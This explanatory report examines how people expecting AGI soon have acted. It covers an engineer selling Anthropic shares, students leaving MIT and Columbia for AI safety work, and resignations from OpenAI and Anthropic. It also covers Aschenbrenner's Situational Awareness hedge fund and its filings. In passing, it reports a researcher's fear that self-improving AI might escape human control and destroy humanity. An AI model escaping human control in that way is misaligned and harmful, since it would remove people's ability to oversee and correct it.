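Suppose an Anthropic engineer earns $400,000 a year and has 60,000 vested shares and $300,000 in other savings. If she sold the shares at $83 each and paid a third of the proceeds in tax, she would keep $3.3 million. After tax, the shares make up 92% of her savings, and her salary depends on the same company.

She can sell 6,000 shares on the first day and 21,000 after the annual results, or 45% of her shares in all. If she sells all 27,000 at $83, she ends up with about $1.5 million in cash after tax and 33,000 shares. The table shows her total savings after tax if the price then triples or falls by 75%.

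| | Keeps all her shares | Sells 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Price triples | $10.3 million | $7.3 million |
| Price falls by 75% | $1.1 million | $2.3 million |

If she cared only about her average wealth, she would keep all her shares if she thought the chance of tripling was above 27%. But an extra dollar is worth more to her when she has less. If γ = 1, as in the earlier examples of the consumption rule, keeping all her shares beats selling 45% only if the chance of tripling is above about 67%.

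Her job is another reason to sell, because a slump that cut Anthropic's share price by 75% might also lead to layoffs there when few other AI companies were hiring. If she lost $500,000 of after-tax pay before finding other work, the threshold would rise to about 75%.

An Anthropic engineer who expects AGI soon might reasonably keep her shares if she also thinks the company will profit from it. The shares would then protect her if AI took over her job, because they would gain value as wages collapsed. But a competitor might build AGI first, or governments might restrict Anthropic's best models, and she could then lose both her salary and most of her savings. Selling part of her stake and buying shares in many companies that stand to gain from AI would protect her more reliably.

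If she mainly fears extinction, she has a different reason to sell, because she can only spend the money or give it away while people are still alive. However, to sell some of her remaining shares on 17 May 2027 under the 60-day rule, she would have to fix the number and price by 18 March.

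## How have people changed their studies and jobs?

Some people who expect AGI soon have made larger changes than selling shares, such as leaving university, moving into AI safety, living apart from their families or resigning from AI labs. Most of them explained why, so we know more about their motives than about those of employees who sold shares. But several of their reasons would also make sense to someone who expected AGI in 2060.

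### Three students who left

Joshua Clymer was studying mathematics and computer science at Columbia University when he decided in autumn 2022 to take a gap year. He told Marketplace that AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, so two more years of study seemed a waste. He also wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help prevent a catastrophe and while the job still existed.

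Clymer became a project manager at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs. He then moved to METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and studied how they might cause catastrophic harm. METR's *Josh Clymer* lists him as a former employee. *Joshua Clymer*, his profile on the site of MATS, which trains AI-safety researchers, says he works at Redwood Research on safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe). *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025), a post on Redwood's blog, discusses one reason alignment could be hard. Three years after leaving Columbia to work on AI safety, he was still in the field.

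Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and would normally have graduated in 2027. She told Forbes in 2025 that she had left because she was worried she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". The headline of Landymore's summary of the Forbes report, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, makes her sound certain of the date. She expected extinction in a large majority of scenarios, but said only that it might come before her graduation. She had also hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe and was apparently disappointed, which would be a reason to leave regardless of when she expected AGI.

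Blair became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and told Forbes she had no plans to return to MIT. Her LessWrong page lists AI-safety newsletters up to April 2026, and she invites messages there about promising opportunities in the field.

The third student, whom Marketplace didn't name, was Clymer's officemate in 2023. He had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so quickly.

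All three went to work at the Center for AI Safety, so their cases are better evidence about one small non-profit than about students in general. A reporter would also find them much more easily than a student who left for the same reason and ended up unemployed.

### When is it worth finishing a degree?

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had helped run the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes an argument for leaving college. He said that if AI will automate someone's career by the end of the decade, every year in college takes a year off a short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six.

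The argument leaves out how much the degree raises pay in each remaining year of work. Suppose a student has two years left and pays $40,000 a year in fees. She can leave now for a job that pays $80,000 a year, or graduate and earn $100,000. The table shows her total earnings minus fees, ignoring tax, pay rises and interest.

| Years until AI takes her job | Leaves now | Graduates first |
|---|---|---|
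| 6 | $480,000 | $320,000 |
| 14 | $1,120,000 | $1,120,000 |
| 20 | $1,600,000 | $1,720,000 |
| 40 | $3,200,000 | $3,720,000 |

With these numbers, the degree pays off only if her career lasts more than 14 years. If Jurković's dates are right, she should leave. If AI took her job only at the end of Clymer's two decades, she would do slightly better to stay. Clymer's forecast about jobs therefore doesn't justify leaving on financial grounds unless he expected to lose his own job well before then, and his wish to prevent a catastrophe is a much better reason to leave.

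She also has to allow for being wrong. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years. Suppose she thinks AI will take her job in either six years or 40. Leaving then gives her higher expected earnings only if she puts the chance of six years above about 76%. She would need less confidence if she could take a leave of absence and return later, as students on a gap year usually can.

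Few people in the AI industry seem to have firm advice for students. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews researchers at the leading labs off the record, asked them what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old. She told Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all had no idea, although most expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years.

### Would universities notice?

Even at the most selective American universities, a few percent of students don't graduate within six years. If 4% of the roughly 1,100 undergraduates who enter MIT each year don't finish, that is 44 people per class, and they leave because of illness, money, family or a business idea as well as fear of AI. One or two more students like Blair wouldn't noticeably change the total.

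Even a clear rise in dropouts would be hard to interpret. Landymore writes that many students are leaving to join AI start-ups. Some may expect AGI soon, but others may just see a good chance to get rich. To measure the effect of expecting AGI soon, a university would have to ask students who leave why they are going, and ask those who stay whether they had considered leaving.

### Moving into AI safety

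Some students who finish their degrees also go into AI safety. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that at least 15 members of their student group found roles in the field that academic year. They describe the year as an outlier, so other universities may not have had similar results.

Shorter timelines might explain a year like that, since someone who expects AGI by 2030 has to start soon to have any influence on it. But students' choices also depend on which jobs are available. Anthropic alone has more than five times as many employees as at the end of 2024, and although most of them presumably don't work on safety, growth on that scale gives graduates interested in AI many more jobs to apply for. The Georgia Tech organisers also emphasise recruitment, and advise other groups to look for talented people among those who join the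 introductory fellowship and invest heavily in them.

The number of people hired doesn't show whether AI safety is growing because more people want to work in it or because there is more money for new positions. Suppose employers go from 100 openings a year to 200 and fill them all, so the field gains 100 more recruits a year than before. If applications rise from 1,000 to 4,000 over the same period, interest in the field has grown faster than the number of jobs. If they rise only to 1,500, money for new positions is the better explanation.

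Even a surge in applications wouldn't show that timelines were the cause. More people might apply because they worry more about AI, without expecting it any sooner, or because the work has become better paid or more respectable. Sun thinks status has a large effect on what young people choose. She said "doomer" has become an insult for cautious people in Silicon Valley, which puts some of them off working on safety, although technical safety research has suffered less than policy work.

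Someone who gives up a good alternative provides better evidence that they expect AGI soon than someone who takes the best job on offer. Clymer and Blair each gave up at least some time at a famous university. A graduate who joins an AI lab's safety team may give up nothing, since labs pay extremely well. Fore (2026) reports that OpenAI pays its roughly 4,000 workers an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based compensation.

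### Eight months a year away from home

The parent on the EA Forum who put off having a second child was also spending two thirds of his time in San Francisco, while his wife and child lived in Boston. He said he was putting his career ahead of his family in ways he normally wouldn't. If he still thought, as he had in 2019, that AGI was about 30 years away, he would probably have been looking to settle in Boston, even if that made him somewhat less productive.

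He is also the respondent who opted out of workplace pensions. He wrote that he had mostly returned to his usual level of happiness, but that he was probably somewhat grimmer than before and felt small flashes of sadness every day.

His account is anonymous and nobody can check it, but it is unusually informative because he says what he would have done if he had expected AGI later. Most people who describe working harder don't say this, so a reader can't tell whether they would have worked as hard anyway. Ambitious people in San Francisco were already working long hours and neglecting their families before anyone there expected AGI.

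Someone with the same timeline could reasonably do the opposite and spend the remaining years at home. Clymer told Marketplace that he felt as though a doctor had given him a diagnosis and that he wanted to be able to go home and hug his parents. Which choice makes sense depends largely on whether someone believes his work can change the outcome, and the Boston parent seems to have believed that his could.

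### Balwit's last years of work

Avital Balwit was 25 and chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive when she published a well-known personal essay, *My last three years of work*, in May 2024. She wrote that the next three years might be the last in which she worked (Balwit, 2024). The essay later appeared as *My last five years of work*, which moves the date from 2027 to 2029.

Fortune (2024) presented Balwit as one of a growing number of senior technology workers who fear that AI will replace them. She did expect AI to replace her, but much of her essay is fairly cheerful about it. She argues that people could be happy without jobs, because much of the misery of unemployment comes from losing money and feeling ashamed. She cites a study of Canadian workers in April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. Those who had been temporarily laid off reported less distress than those who were still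 working, perhaps because so many others were in the same position and the government was supporting them.

That evidence only weakly supports a life without work, because the difference had disappeared by May, the workers' stress rose later in the pandemic, and they expected to return to work. Balwit also assumes that a basic income or something similar will cover people's bills, which excludes a future in which wages collapse and nobody shares the gains.

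She expects AI to first take over work that people can do remotely, such as copywriting, tax preparation and customer service. Electricians, plumbers and gardeners should keep their jobs much longer, because robots are improving more slowly than language models. People may also still prefer a human babysitter, counsellor or priest even if AI could do the job as well. On this forecast, someone who mainly wanted to stay employed would retrain for one of these occupations.

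Balwit doesn't say that she planned to become an electrician, or that she had changed her working life at all. She already had a job close to the people building AGI, where she may have had more influence, and probably more pay, than she would have as an electrician. The only person in the essay who had changed his behaviour is a well-known AI researcher, whom she doesn't name. He was practising for life after AGI by taking up jiu-jitsu and surfing, which he wasn't especially good at, to learn to enjoy doing things without excelling at them.

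Sharon Korinek, who told Marketplace she hadn't gone back to office work because she didn't see the point, made a much larger change.

### Kokotajlo and the OpenAI exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in spring 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. His departure became well known because he refused to sign a document.

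OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a long agreement that included promises not to disparage the company and to keep the agreement secret. Those who didn't sign within 60 days risked losing even their vested equity, which most companies let people keep when they resign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its tender offers, so even those who kept their equity had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

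Kokotajlo didn't sign, because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI later. He wrote on LessWrong that the equity he had given up was probably at least 85% of what his family's net worth would have been if he had kept it. That would make it worth more than five times as much as everything else the family owned. He added that they were doing fine, and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

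Kokotajlo probably kept the money. After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never enforced them, as Getahun reported for Business Insider. Altman offered to fix the agreements of former employees who had signed, though his offer didn't mention people who had refused. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, introduced Kokotajlo as someone who had *risked* giving up millions of dollars. Sobat reproduces publicity for a July 2026 interview with the claim that he "walked away from $2 million". "Risked" fits better with what Altman said.

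What Kokotajlo expected to lose is better evidence of his beliefs than what he finally lost. When he refused, he thought he would lose the equity. Some LessWrong users wanted to raise money to compensate him and encourage others to refuse, but they suggested it only after he had decided.

Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he cared about being able to speak freely, but weak evidence of when he expected AGI, because someone who thought AGI was 30 years away might also refuse to promise lifelong silence about a company he distrusted. His forecasts are much better evidence of his timeline. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a path to AGI by 2027. In September 2025 he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029, according to the interview summary *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*.

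He estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI left within several months, reducing their number from about 30 to 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Their departures are hard to interpret as a group. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who helped lead some of this work, had been in an awkward position since he tried to remove Altman as chief executive. Cullen O'Keefe left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. William Saunders at first declined to say why he had resigned.

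### Two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, he left because he didn't want to take part in an industry-wide race to build AI that can improve itself, which he thought might escape human control and destroy humanity.

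Coxon had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

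Coxon also said the industry was on track for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". That is the end of 2027, less than 16 months after he resigned.

He told Axios that Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any of their equity vests. So his first shares would have vested around early November, and the company was already preparing for its listing when he resigned. He gave up the chance to earn shares but never owned any, although Forlini (2026) writes in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he gave up his shares.

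Axios doesn't give the size of his grant. Suppose, for example, that a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, with nothing vesting before six months. If she resigns after four months, she gets nothing. If she resigns after six months, she leaves with $500,000. That $500,000 is the best measure of what she loses by resigning early, because she would have to keep working for the remaining $3.5 million in either case.

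Waiting until November would have used up about an eighth of the time Coxon expected to have before AGI, but very little of the time left for someone who expected it in 2040. His decision not to wait therefore fits a very short timeline better than Kokotajlo's refusal does, though it would also fit if he was just unwilling to keep doing work he thought was wrong.

He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. That is true, but he still owns equity in OpenAI and would profit if it became more valuable. If anything, this stake makes him more credible, because he was calling for a slowdown that could hurt both companies.

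Forlini and other journalists complained that Coxon's announcement was vague and revealed nothing new about either lab. Their criticism matters less for judging what he believes than for judging whether he is right about AI, because few people would give up a large grant just before a listing to support a view they didn't hold.

### Other departures from Anthropic

To Vima describes Coxon as one of the first people to leave Anthropic over fears about AI safety. Another was Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there until he resigned in February 2026. He warned that the world was in peril and went to study poetry. His concerns seem to have gone beyond when AGI would arrive. Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* mentions his work on whether AI assistants might make people "less human".

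Two of Sharma's colleagues at Anthropic, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, announced the week before that they had left for new ventures. A count of senior people leaving Anthropic that month would include all three, but only Sharma connected his departure with danger, and he didn't say that AGI was a few years away.

### Most people stay

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so Coxon and Sharma make up fewer than one in 2,500. If a tenth of the staff left each year for ordinary reasons, about 530 people would go, and resignations on principle would not be noticeable in the company's turnover. These figures are not evidence that the other employees think AGI is far off or feel safe.

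When Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed that staff earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this within ten years above 10%, according to Forlini, but stayed in his job. Coxon and more than 1,000 other AI researchers had also signed a statement urging governments to prepare a way of slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too.

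Someone who expects AGI soon may stay at a lab because she thinks her work makes AGI safer, and a short timeline strengthens that argument. If AGI is three years away, a safety researcher who leaves may not have time to gain similar influence elsewhere. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes a move in the opposite direction to Coxon's. He left the grant-maker to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and he discusses at length whether people who care about safety should work at companies like Anthropic.

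Sun found other motives in her interviews. Some researchers were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, while others thought someone would build it even if they didn't. Some feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" after AI had taken over most work, and wanted to secure their own future first. That fear is a good reason to stay at a lab and collect shares, and some households would save hard for a similar reason if they expected wages to collapse.

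A few influential people in the field told Sun they were indifferent to whether humans or AIs would run the world, or even preferred AIs. She doesn't think this view is common within the labs. A researcher who hopes AI will replace humanity could apply for the same job, with much the same CV, as one who wants to prevent it. Sun promised her subjects anonymity and gave no counts, so we can't tell how common each motive is.

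Leaving work also doesn't show whether someone expects AGI soon. Jennifer Kerns retired in March 2026, aged 60, after more than 30 years in the technology industry, most recently at the Microsoft subsidiary GitHub. Rogelberg (2026), in *More tech workers are retiring early*, quotes her as saying that AI is "a bubble that's going to burst". AI had become the company's sole focus, and she didn't want to work with it. She also left because she was already planning to retire and most of her managers had gone. Sharon Korinek stayed out of office work because of AI too, but she expected it to become smarter than most people.

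People who take short timelines equally seriously can leave the same company for very different work. Kokotajlo went from OpenAI to a non-profit that publishes forecasts, while his former colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner went into finance.

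## Which funds were founded on the expectation of AGI, and on what terms?

Aschenbrenner founded Situational Awareness, the best-documented AGI-thesis fund, meaning one whose managers say they chose its holdings because they expect AGI to come sooner, or matter more, than markets assume. It is a hedge fund, a type of fund that takes money mainly from wealthy people and institutions and can borrow or bet that prices will fall. Its assets reached about $45 billion before losses in July 2026 forced it to sell nearly all its listed shares, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

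### Which funds qualify?

This section counts a fund as founded on the expectation of AGI if its managers have given that as their reason, in public or to their investors. Holdings alone aren't enough evidence, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who only expects companies to build a lot of data centres could both fill a fund with chipmakers and power companies.

The corporate website of Situational Awareness would not be enough to show that the fund was founded on the expectation of AGI. On its "About" page, the firm says it invests in companies that develop AI and in companies that AI may help or harm. Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, reports that the firm expects AI to affect global investment returns more than anything else over the next ten years. Many technology investors with no view on AGI would agree with that.

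Aschenbrenner's fund counts as founded on the expectation of AGI because of his own statements. He calls it an AGI-focused investment firm on his personal site, according to the blogger kiankyars (2026), who reconstructed the fund's history from public filings. On a podcast in June 2024, he said that if markets priced in AGI the next day, an investor could "maybe make 100x".

Funds that use AI to choose their trades don't qualify, since machine learning may help predict prices whether or not AGI is near. These funds managed about 1.2% to 1.4% of hedge-fund assets from 2022 to 2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*. The Transformative AI Fund from EA Funds doesn't qualify either. Its managers expect transformative AI, but they make grants, mostly for AI safety and governance, and donors get no financial return.

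### From OpenAI to finance

Aschenbrenner had never worked as a professional investor. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports that he entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class at 19. He then worked for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, alongside Avital Balwit, whom he has since married, and William MacAskill, who later made the growth bet with Moll. After FTX collapsed, he joined the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

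OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the company. He thought the real reason was a memo in which he had called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI said his security concerns hadn't led to his departure.

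Whichever account is right, he didn't choose to leave, so his departure is much weaker evidence of his beliefs than Kokotajlo's or Coxon's resignation is of theirs. His decision to start a fund afterwards is stronger evidence. Some former colleagues suspected that he had prepared it while still at OpenAI. The firm's legal entity was created in Delaware on 6 May 2024, the earliest date in the public record, but he may have been planning the fund before then.

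### The essay and its dates

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. AI researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, but he used it to mean the foresight he attributed to a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs.

He extrapolated from two trends. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms had been making that power go roughly three times further each year. Combined, the two trends come to about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. He also expected developers to turn chatbots into agents that could work for long periods on their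 own.

He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", by which he meant AI that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Many copies of it could then speed up AI research and produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by the end of the decade.

The argument's weakest step is from growth in computing power to growth in ability. The computing power a model used is easy to measure, but "preschooler" and "high-school student" are loose analogies, and another 10,000-fold increase may not produce another jump of the same size. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and a friend of Aschenbrenner's, put the argument conditionally when he told Goldman that if the trend continues, "we end up in some pretty wild places".

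In the essay, Aschenbrenner also compared AI in 2024 to Covid in early 2020, when the few people who understood exponential growth could bet on a crash before it came. He said on the podcast that "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI, as it would if wages collapsed and people lived on what they owned.

His fund was meant to profit mainly from what AI developers would have to buy, such as chips, memory, data centres and electricity. Its results are therefore a poor test of the essay's claims, for the same reason that Nvidia's gains are weak evidence that AGI is near.

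Aschenbrenner seems to have believed much of the essay before he had a fund to promote. A former OpenAI employee remembered him presenting some of the same themes at a company meeting, before he was fired. Still, Goldman found that some AI-safety researchers thought he had sold out by turning their warnings into a pitch to investors.

Aschenbrenner's forecast dates have also hardly changed since. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) covers the 167-page letter he sent to investors in November 2026. In the letter, he predicts superhuman AI researchers at the end of 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026). He also gives a 10% chance that governments will shut AI down completely after a catastrophe.

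### Who backed the fund?

Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner launched the fund at the same time as the essay, but he took several months to start investing other people's money. The fund filed its first notice of an offering on 23 September 2024 and made its first sale to investors on 1 November.

Accounts of the fund's starting size differ. One figure is about $225 million, while the November 2026 letter gives a bit over $100 million, according to Freedom Bunker. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* also says he raised $100 million. Both figures could be right if the smaller one is for the first day and the larger one includes money received over the following weeks. The fund's Form 13F listed $254.8 million of US-traded shares at the end of December 2024, though the fund may have borrowed to buy some of them.

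The first large investors were Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both later took AI jobs at Meta. At least two of them knew of Aschenbrenner well before the essay. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman contacted him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023.

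Professional investors joined them, including Dan Sundheim, who founded the hedge fund firm D1 Capital Partners, and the trading firm Jane Street, which rarely gives money to outside managers. Pension funds and university endowments usually supply much of the money in very large hedge funds, but most institutions stayed away because Aschenbrenner had no investment record. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. In 2025 the consultancy Aksia met Aschenbrenner and praised his intellect and connections, but warned its clients that hubris might lead to poor risk management, especially if he borrowed heavily.

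By March 2026, the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors, an average of about $19 million each. The minimum investment was $5 million. A separate vehicle collected about $25 million from 32 people in late 2024, an average of roughly $780,000 each, so it may have been for people who couldn't afford the main fund's minimum.

The backers risked their own money and paid fees to do so, which is better evidence of belief than praise for an essay. But it isn't clear what they believed. An investor might expect AGI by 2027, think AI shares will rise for a few years, or think Aschenbrenner is unusually clever. A $5 million stake is also a small part of a billionaire's fortune.

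Carl Shulman, the fund's director of research, had forecast AI progress for years and was well known among AI-safety researchers. He had also worked at Clarium Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund, so he brought some of the financial experience that Aschenbrenner lacked. A filing from August 2025 names him as co-portfolio manager. He owns between 25% and 50% of the adviser, the company that runs the fund and collects its fees, and Aschenbrenner owns between 50% and 75%.

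### What did Aschenbrenner stand to lose?

A spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that Aschenbrenner had "almost all of his net worth" in the fund. If so, he bet a far larger share of his wealth on his thesis than the LessWrong investors who put a few per cent of their savings into Nvidia. The spokesperson gave no amount, and nobody outside the firm can check the claim.

According to the firm's Form ADV, the registration document that US investment advisers file, the adviser and its related persons owned about 4% of the fund in March 2026. That group would include Shulman and other senior staff. The fund was worth a bit over $4 billion after debts at the start of the year, so 4% comes to about $160 million. The filing doesn't show how much of this Aschenbrenner owned, or how much of his share was savings he had brought with him rather than later gains or fees he had left in the fund.

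Both statements can be true. Aschenbrenner could lose nearly everything he had, while outside investors bore about 96% of any loss.

The other terms are less clear. FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP* lists a fee on assets and a share of profits but doesn't give the rates. The filings that kiankyars collected confirm the $5 million minimum but not a lock-up period. A long lock-up would show that the investors were patient or trusted Aschenbrenner. It would also have reduced his risk, because clients who can't withdraw keep paying fees after a bad year.

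According to Wallstreetcn, the offering documents set no limit on what the fund could buy, how much it could put into one company or how much it could borrow. He reported returns to investors quarterly, while most hedge funds report monthly. Some investors complained about how little he told them, and some warned him before the crisis about borrowing.

He also risked his reputation and gave up whatever he could have earned elsewhere, but many founders of ordinary hedge funds do the same.

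### Value Aligned Research Advisors and Turion

The nearest equivalent to Situational Awareness is Value Aligned Research Advisors (VARA), in Princeton, New Jersey. Its leaders have more conventional backgrounds. Ben Hoskin traded bonds and analysed software companies, and David Field worked at the trading firm Hudson River Trading. VARA began managing an account in 2022, at first mainly for philanthropic foundations, according to With Intelligence's *Focus on AI companies fuels fastest-growing hedge fund managers in industry’s history*. It opened its hedge fund in March 2025 with the partners' own capital and had $1 billion of commitments within three months.

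By spring 2026, VARA managed about $20 billion with around 20 staff. Its fund then fell 44% in July and 33% in October, but was still up 13% for the year, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund VARA Plunges 33% in Brutal October for AI Stocks* (2026). Bloomberg describes VARA's portfolio as similar to that of Situational Awareness.

VARA may be an AGI-thesis fund, but having a similar portfolio doesn't make it one. "Value-aligned" is a common phrase among effective altruists, and early business from foundations would fit a link to them, but these are only hints. The published accounts describe a firm that bets on AI infrastructure and may bet against companies that AI will hurt. They don't quote Hoskin or Field on when AGI will arrive, or on whether they expect it at all.

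There is less reason to include Turion, an AI fund backed by Steve Cohen's investment firm Point72. It had over $2 billion by August 2025, according to GDN Online. GDN Online presents such funds as a response to investor demand and compares them with earlier waves of clean-energy funds. A firm like Point72 can offer an AI fund because clients want one, whether or not it expects AGI.

| Fund | Began | Reported size | Stated thesis | Stated date for AGI | AGI-thesis fund? |
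|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | November 2024 | About $45 billion at its peak in 2026 | Markets underestimate AGI | Plausibly 2027, with superintelligence in 2028 | Yes |
| VARA | Account in 2022, hedge fund in March 2025 | About $20 billion in spring 2026 | AI will create winners and losers, particularly in infrastructure | None reported | Possibly |
| Turion | By August 2025 | Over $2 billion in August 2025 | AI as an investment theme | None reported | Probably not |

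Venture funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, are harder to judge. Form 13F doesn't cover private companies, so outsiders often can't see what these funds own or what it is worth. Their reasons for investing can also be ambiguous. For example, a fund started by AI-safety researchers might back companies that test AI systems for faults, which could find customers even if AGI never came.

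Venture funds are also a poor fit for short timelines because they typically run for about ten years. One that opened in 2024 would still be selling its last holdings in 2034, long after Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence. When an investor asked why he was starting a hedge fund instead, he replied that AGI would affect the world economy so much that he could profit from it fully only in the most liquid markets, where investors can trade large amounts quickly. His fund also bought some private stakes, including one in Anthropic.

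### Fees pay the manager either way

A fund manager who is wrong about AI may not lose money, unlike someone who puts her own savings into AI shares. The traditional hedge-fund fee is "2 and 20", which means that each year the manager takes 2% of the clients' assets and 20% of their gains.

Suppose a manager has $40 million of her own in a fund and her clients have $1 billion. She owns about 4% of it, the same share as insiders have at Situational Awareness. The 2% fee brings in $20 million, and she keeps $12 million after paying $8 million for staff and offices. If the fund doubles in a year, she also gets about $200 million of her clients' gains. The table compares her returns, before tax, with those of someone who puts $40 million of savings into the same shares without running a fund.

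| | Shares double | Shares halve |
|---|---|---|
| Invests only her own savings | Gains $40 million | Loses $20 million |
| Runs the fund | Gains $252 million | Loses $8 million |

If both women care only about their average wealth, the first should invest only if she thinks the shares have more than a one in three chance of doubling. The manager comes out ahead on average if that chance is above about 3%, so starting the fund could make sense for her even if she thought her own thesis was very probably wrong. If she had only $10 million of her own at stake, she would make money even if the shares halved.

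A fund manager also has reason to sound surer than she is. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, argues that the investment industry treats conviction as a virtue, although it leads managers to concentrate their holdings and borrow too much (reported in Knab 2026, *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*). A manager who told clients that AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2028 might be better calibrated than one who called it nearly certain, but would probably raise less money.

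The billions Aschenbrenner managed for other people are therefore very weak evidence of his beliefs about AGI. His statements are better evidence, particularly those he made before he had clients, and his own stake adds to that evidence if it really was almost everything he owned.

Most hedge funds limit performance fees after a loss through a rule called a high-water mark. A client whose investment has halved pays no performance fee until it has doubled back to its earlier value. But the rule applies to each client's losses separately, so a manager can charge new clients from their first gain. In November 2026, Aschenbrenner was considering raising more outside money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

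## What did Situational Awareness buy, and what happened to it?

Aschenbrenner may want new money because his fund, Situational Awareness, lost about two thirds of its value in July 2026. It is unusually well documented for a hedge fund, but its filings are easy to misread, and most of its return figures come from his own letters to investors.

### How to read a Form 13F

A Form 13F lists the US-traded shares, and options on those shares, that a large investment manager owned on the last day of a quarter. The manager has 45 days to file it, according to kiankyars, who cites guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The fund therefore didn't have to disclose its holdings at the end of June 2026 until mid-August, two weeks after it had sold most of them.

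The form leaves out private companies, cash, debts, shares that trade only abroad, and short positions. To short a share, a fund borrows it, sells it and buys it back later, so the fund gains if the price falls and loses if it rises. These gaps matter a great deal for Situational Awareness, which owned a private stake in Anthropic, held large positions in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia (listed mainly in Seoul and Tokyo), and shorted software companies with the help of borrowed money.

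Options cause the most confusion in Form 13F filings because the form values an option by the shares it covers, not by what the fund paid for it. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value when the share falls. Suppose a chipmaker's shares cost $100, and a fund pays $4 each for the right to sell a million of them at $90. The fund has spent $4 million, which is the most it can lose, but its filing would list $100 million. If the price drops to $60, the fund makes $26 million after subtracting what it paid for the options.

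The filing for March 2026 totaled $13.68 billion, including $8.46 billion in put options on AI chip companies, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). The total therefore combines bets that shares would rise with bets that they would fall, and comes to $5.22 billion without the puts. If the puts cost 4% of their listed value, as in the example, the fund spent about $340 million on them. Nobody can calculate the real cost from the filing, because it doesn't give the price paid, the fixed price at which the fund may sell, or the date the options expire.

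The headline of Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F* refers to an "$8.5B Bet Against AI Chips", but the article correctly describes the sum as notional, meaning the value of the underlying shares. It isn't clear that the puts were a bet against chipmakers, because a fund that owns a lot of AI shares may buy puts on similar companies as insurance against a crash.

### From bitcoin miners to memory chips

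The fund made two main bets, as AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) explains. It invested in AI developers' suppliers, and it shorted business software companies because Aschenbrenner expected AI to reduce their profits. The short bets depended more directly on what AI could do, since a disappointing model would pose little threat to those companies.

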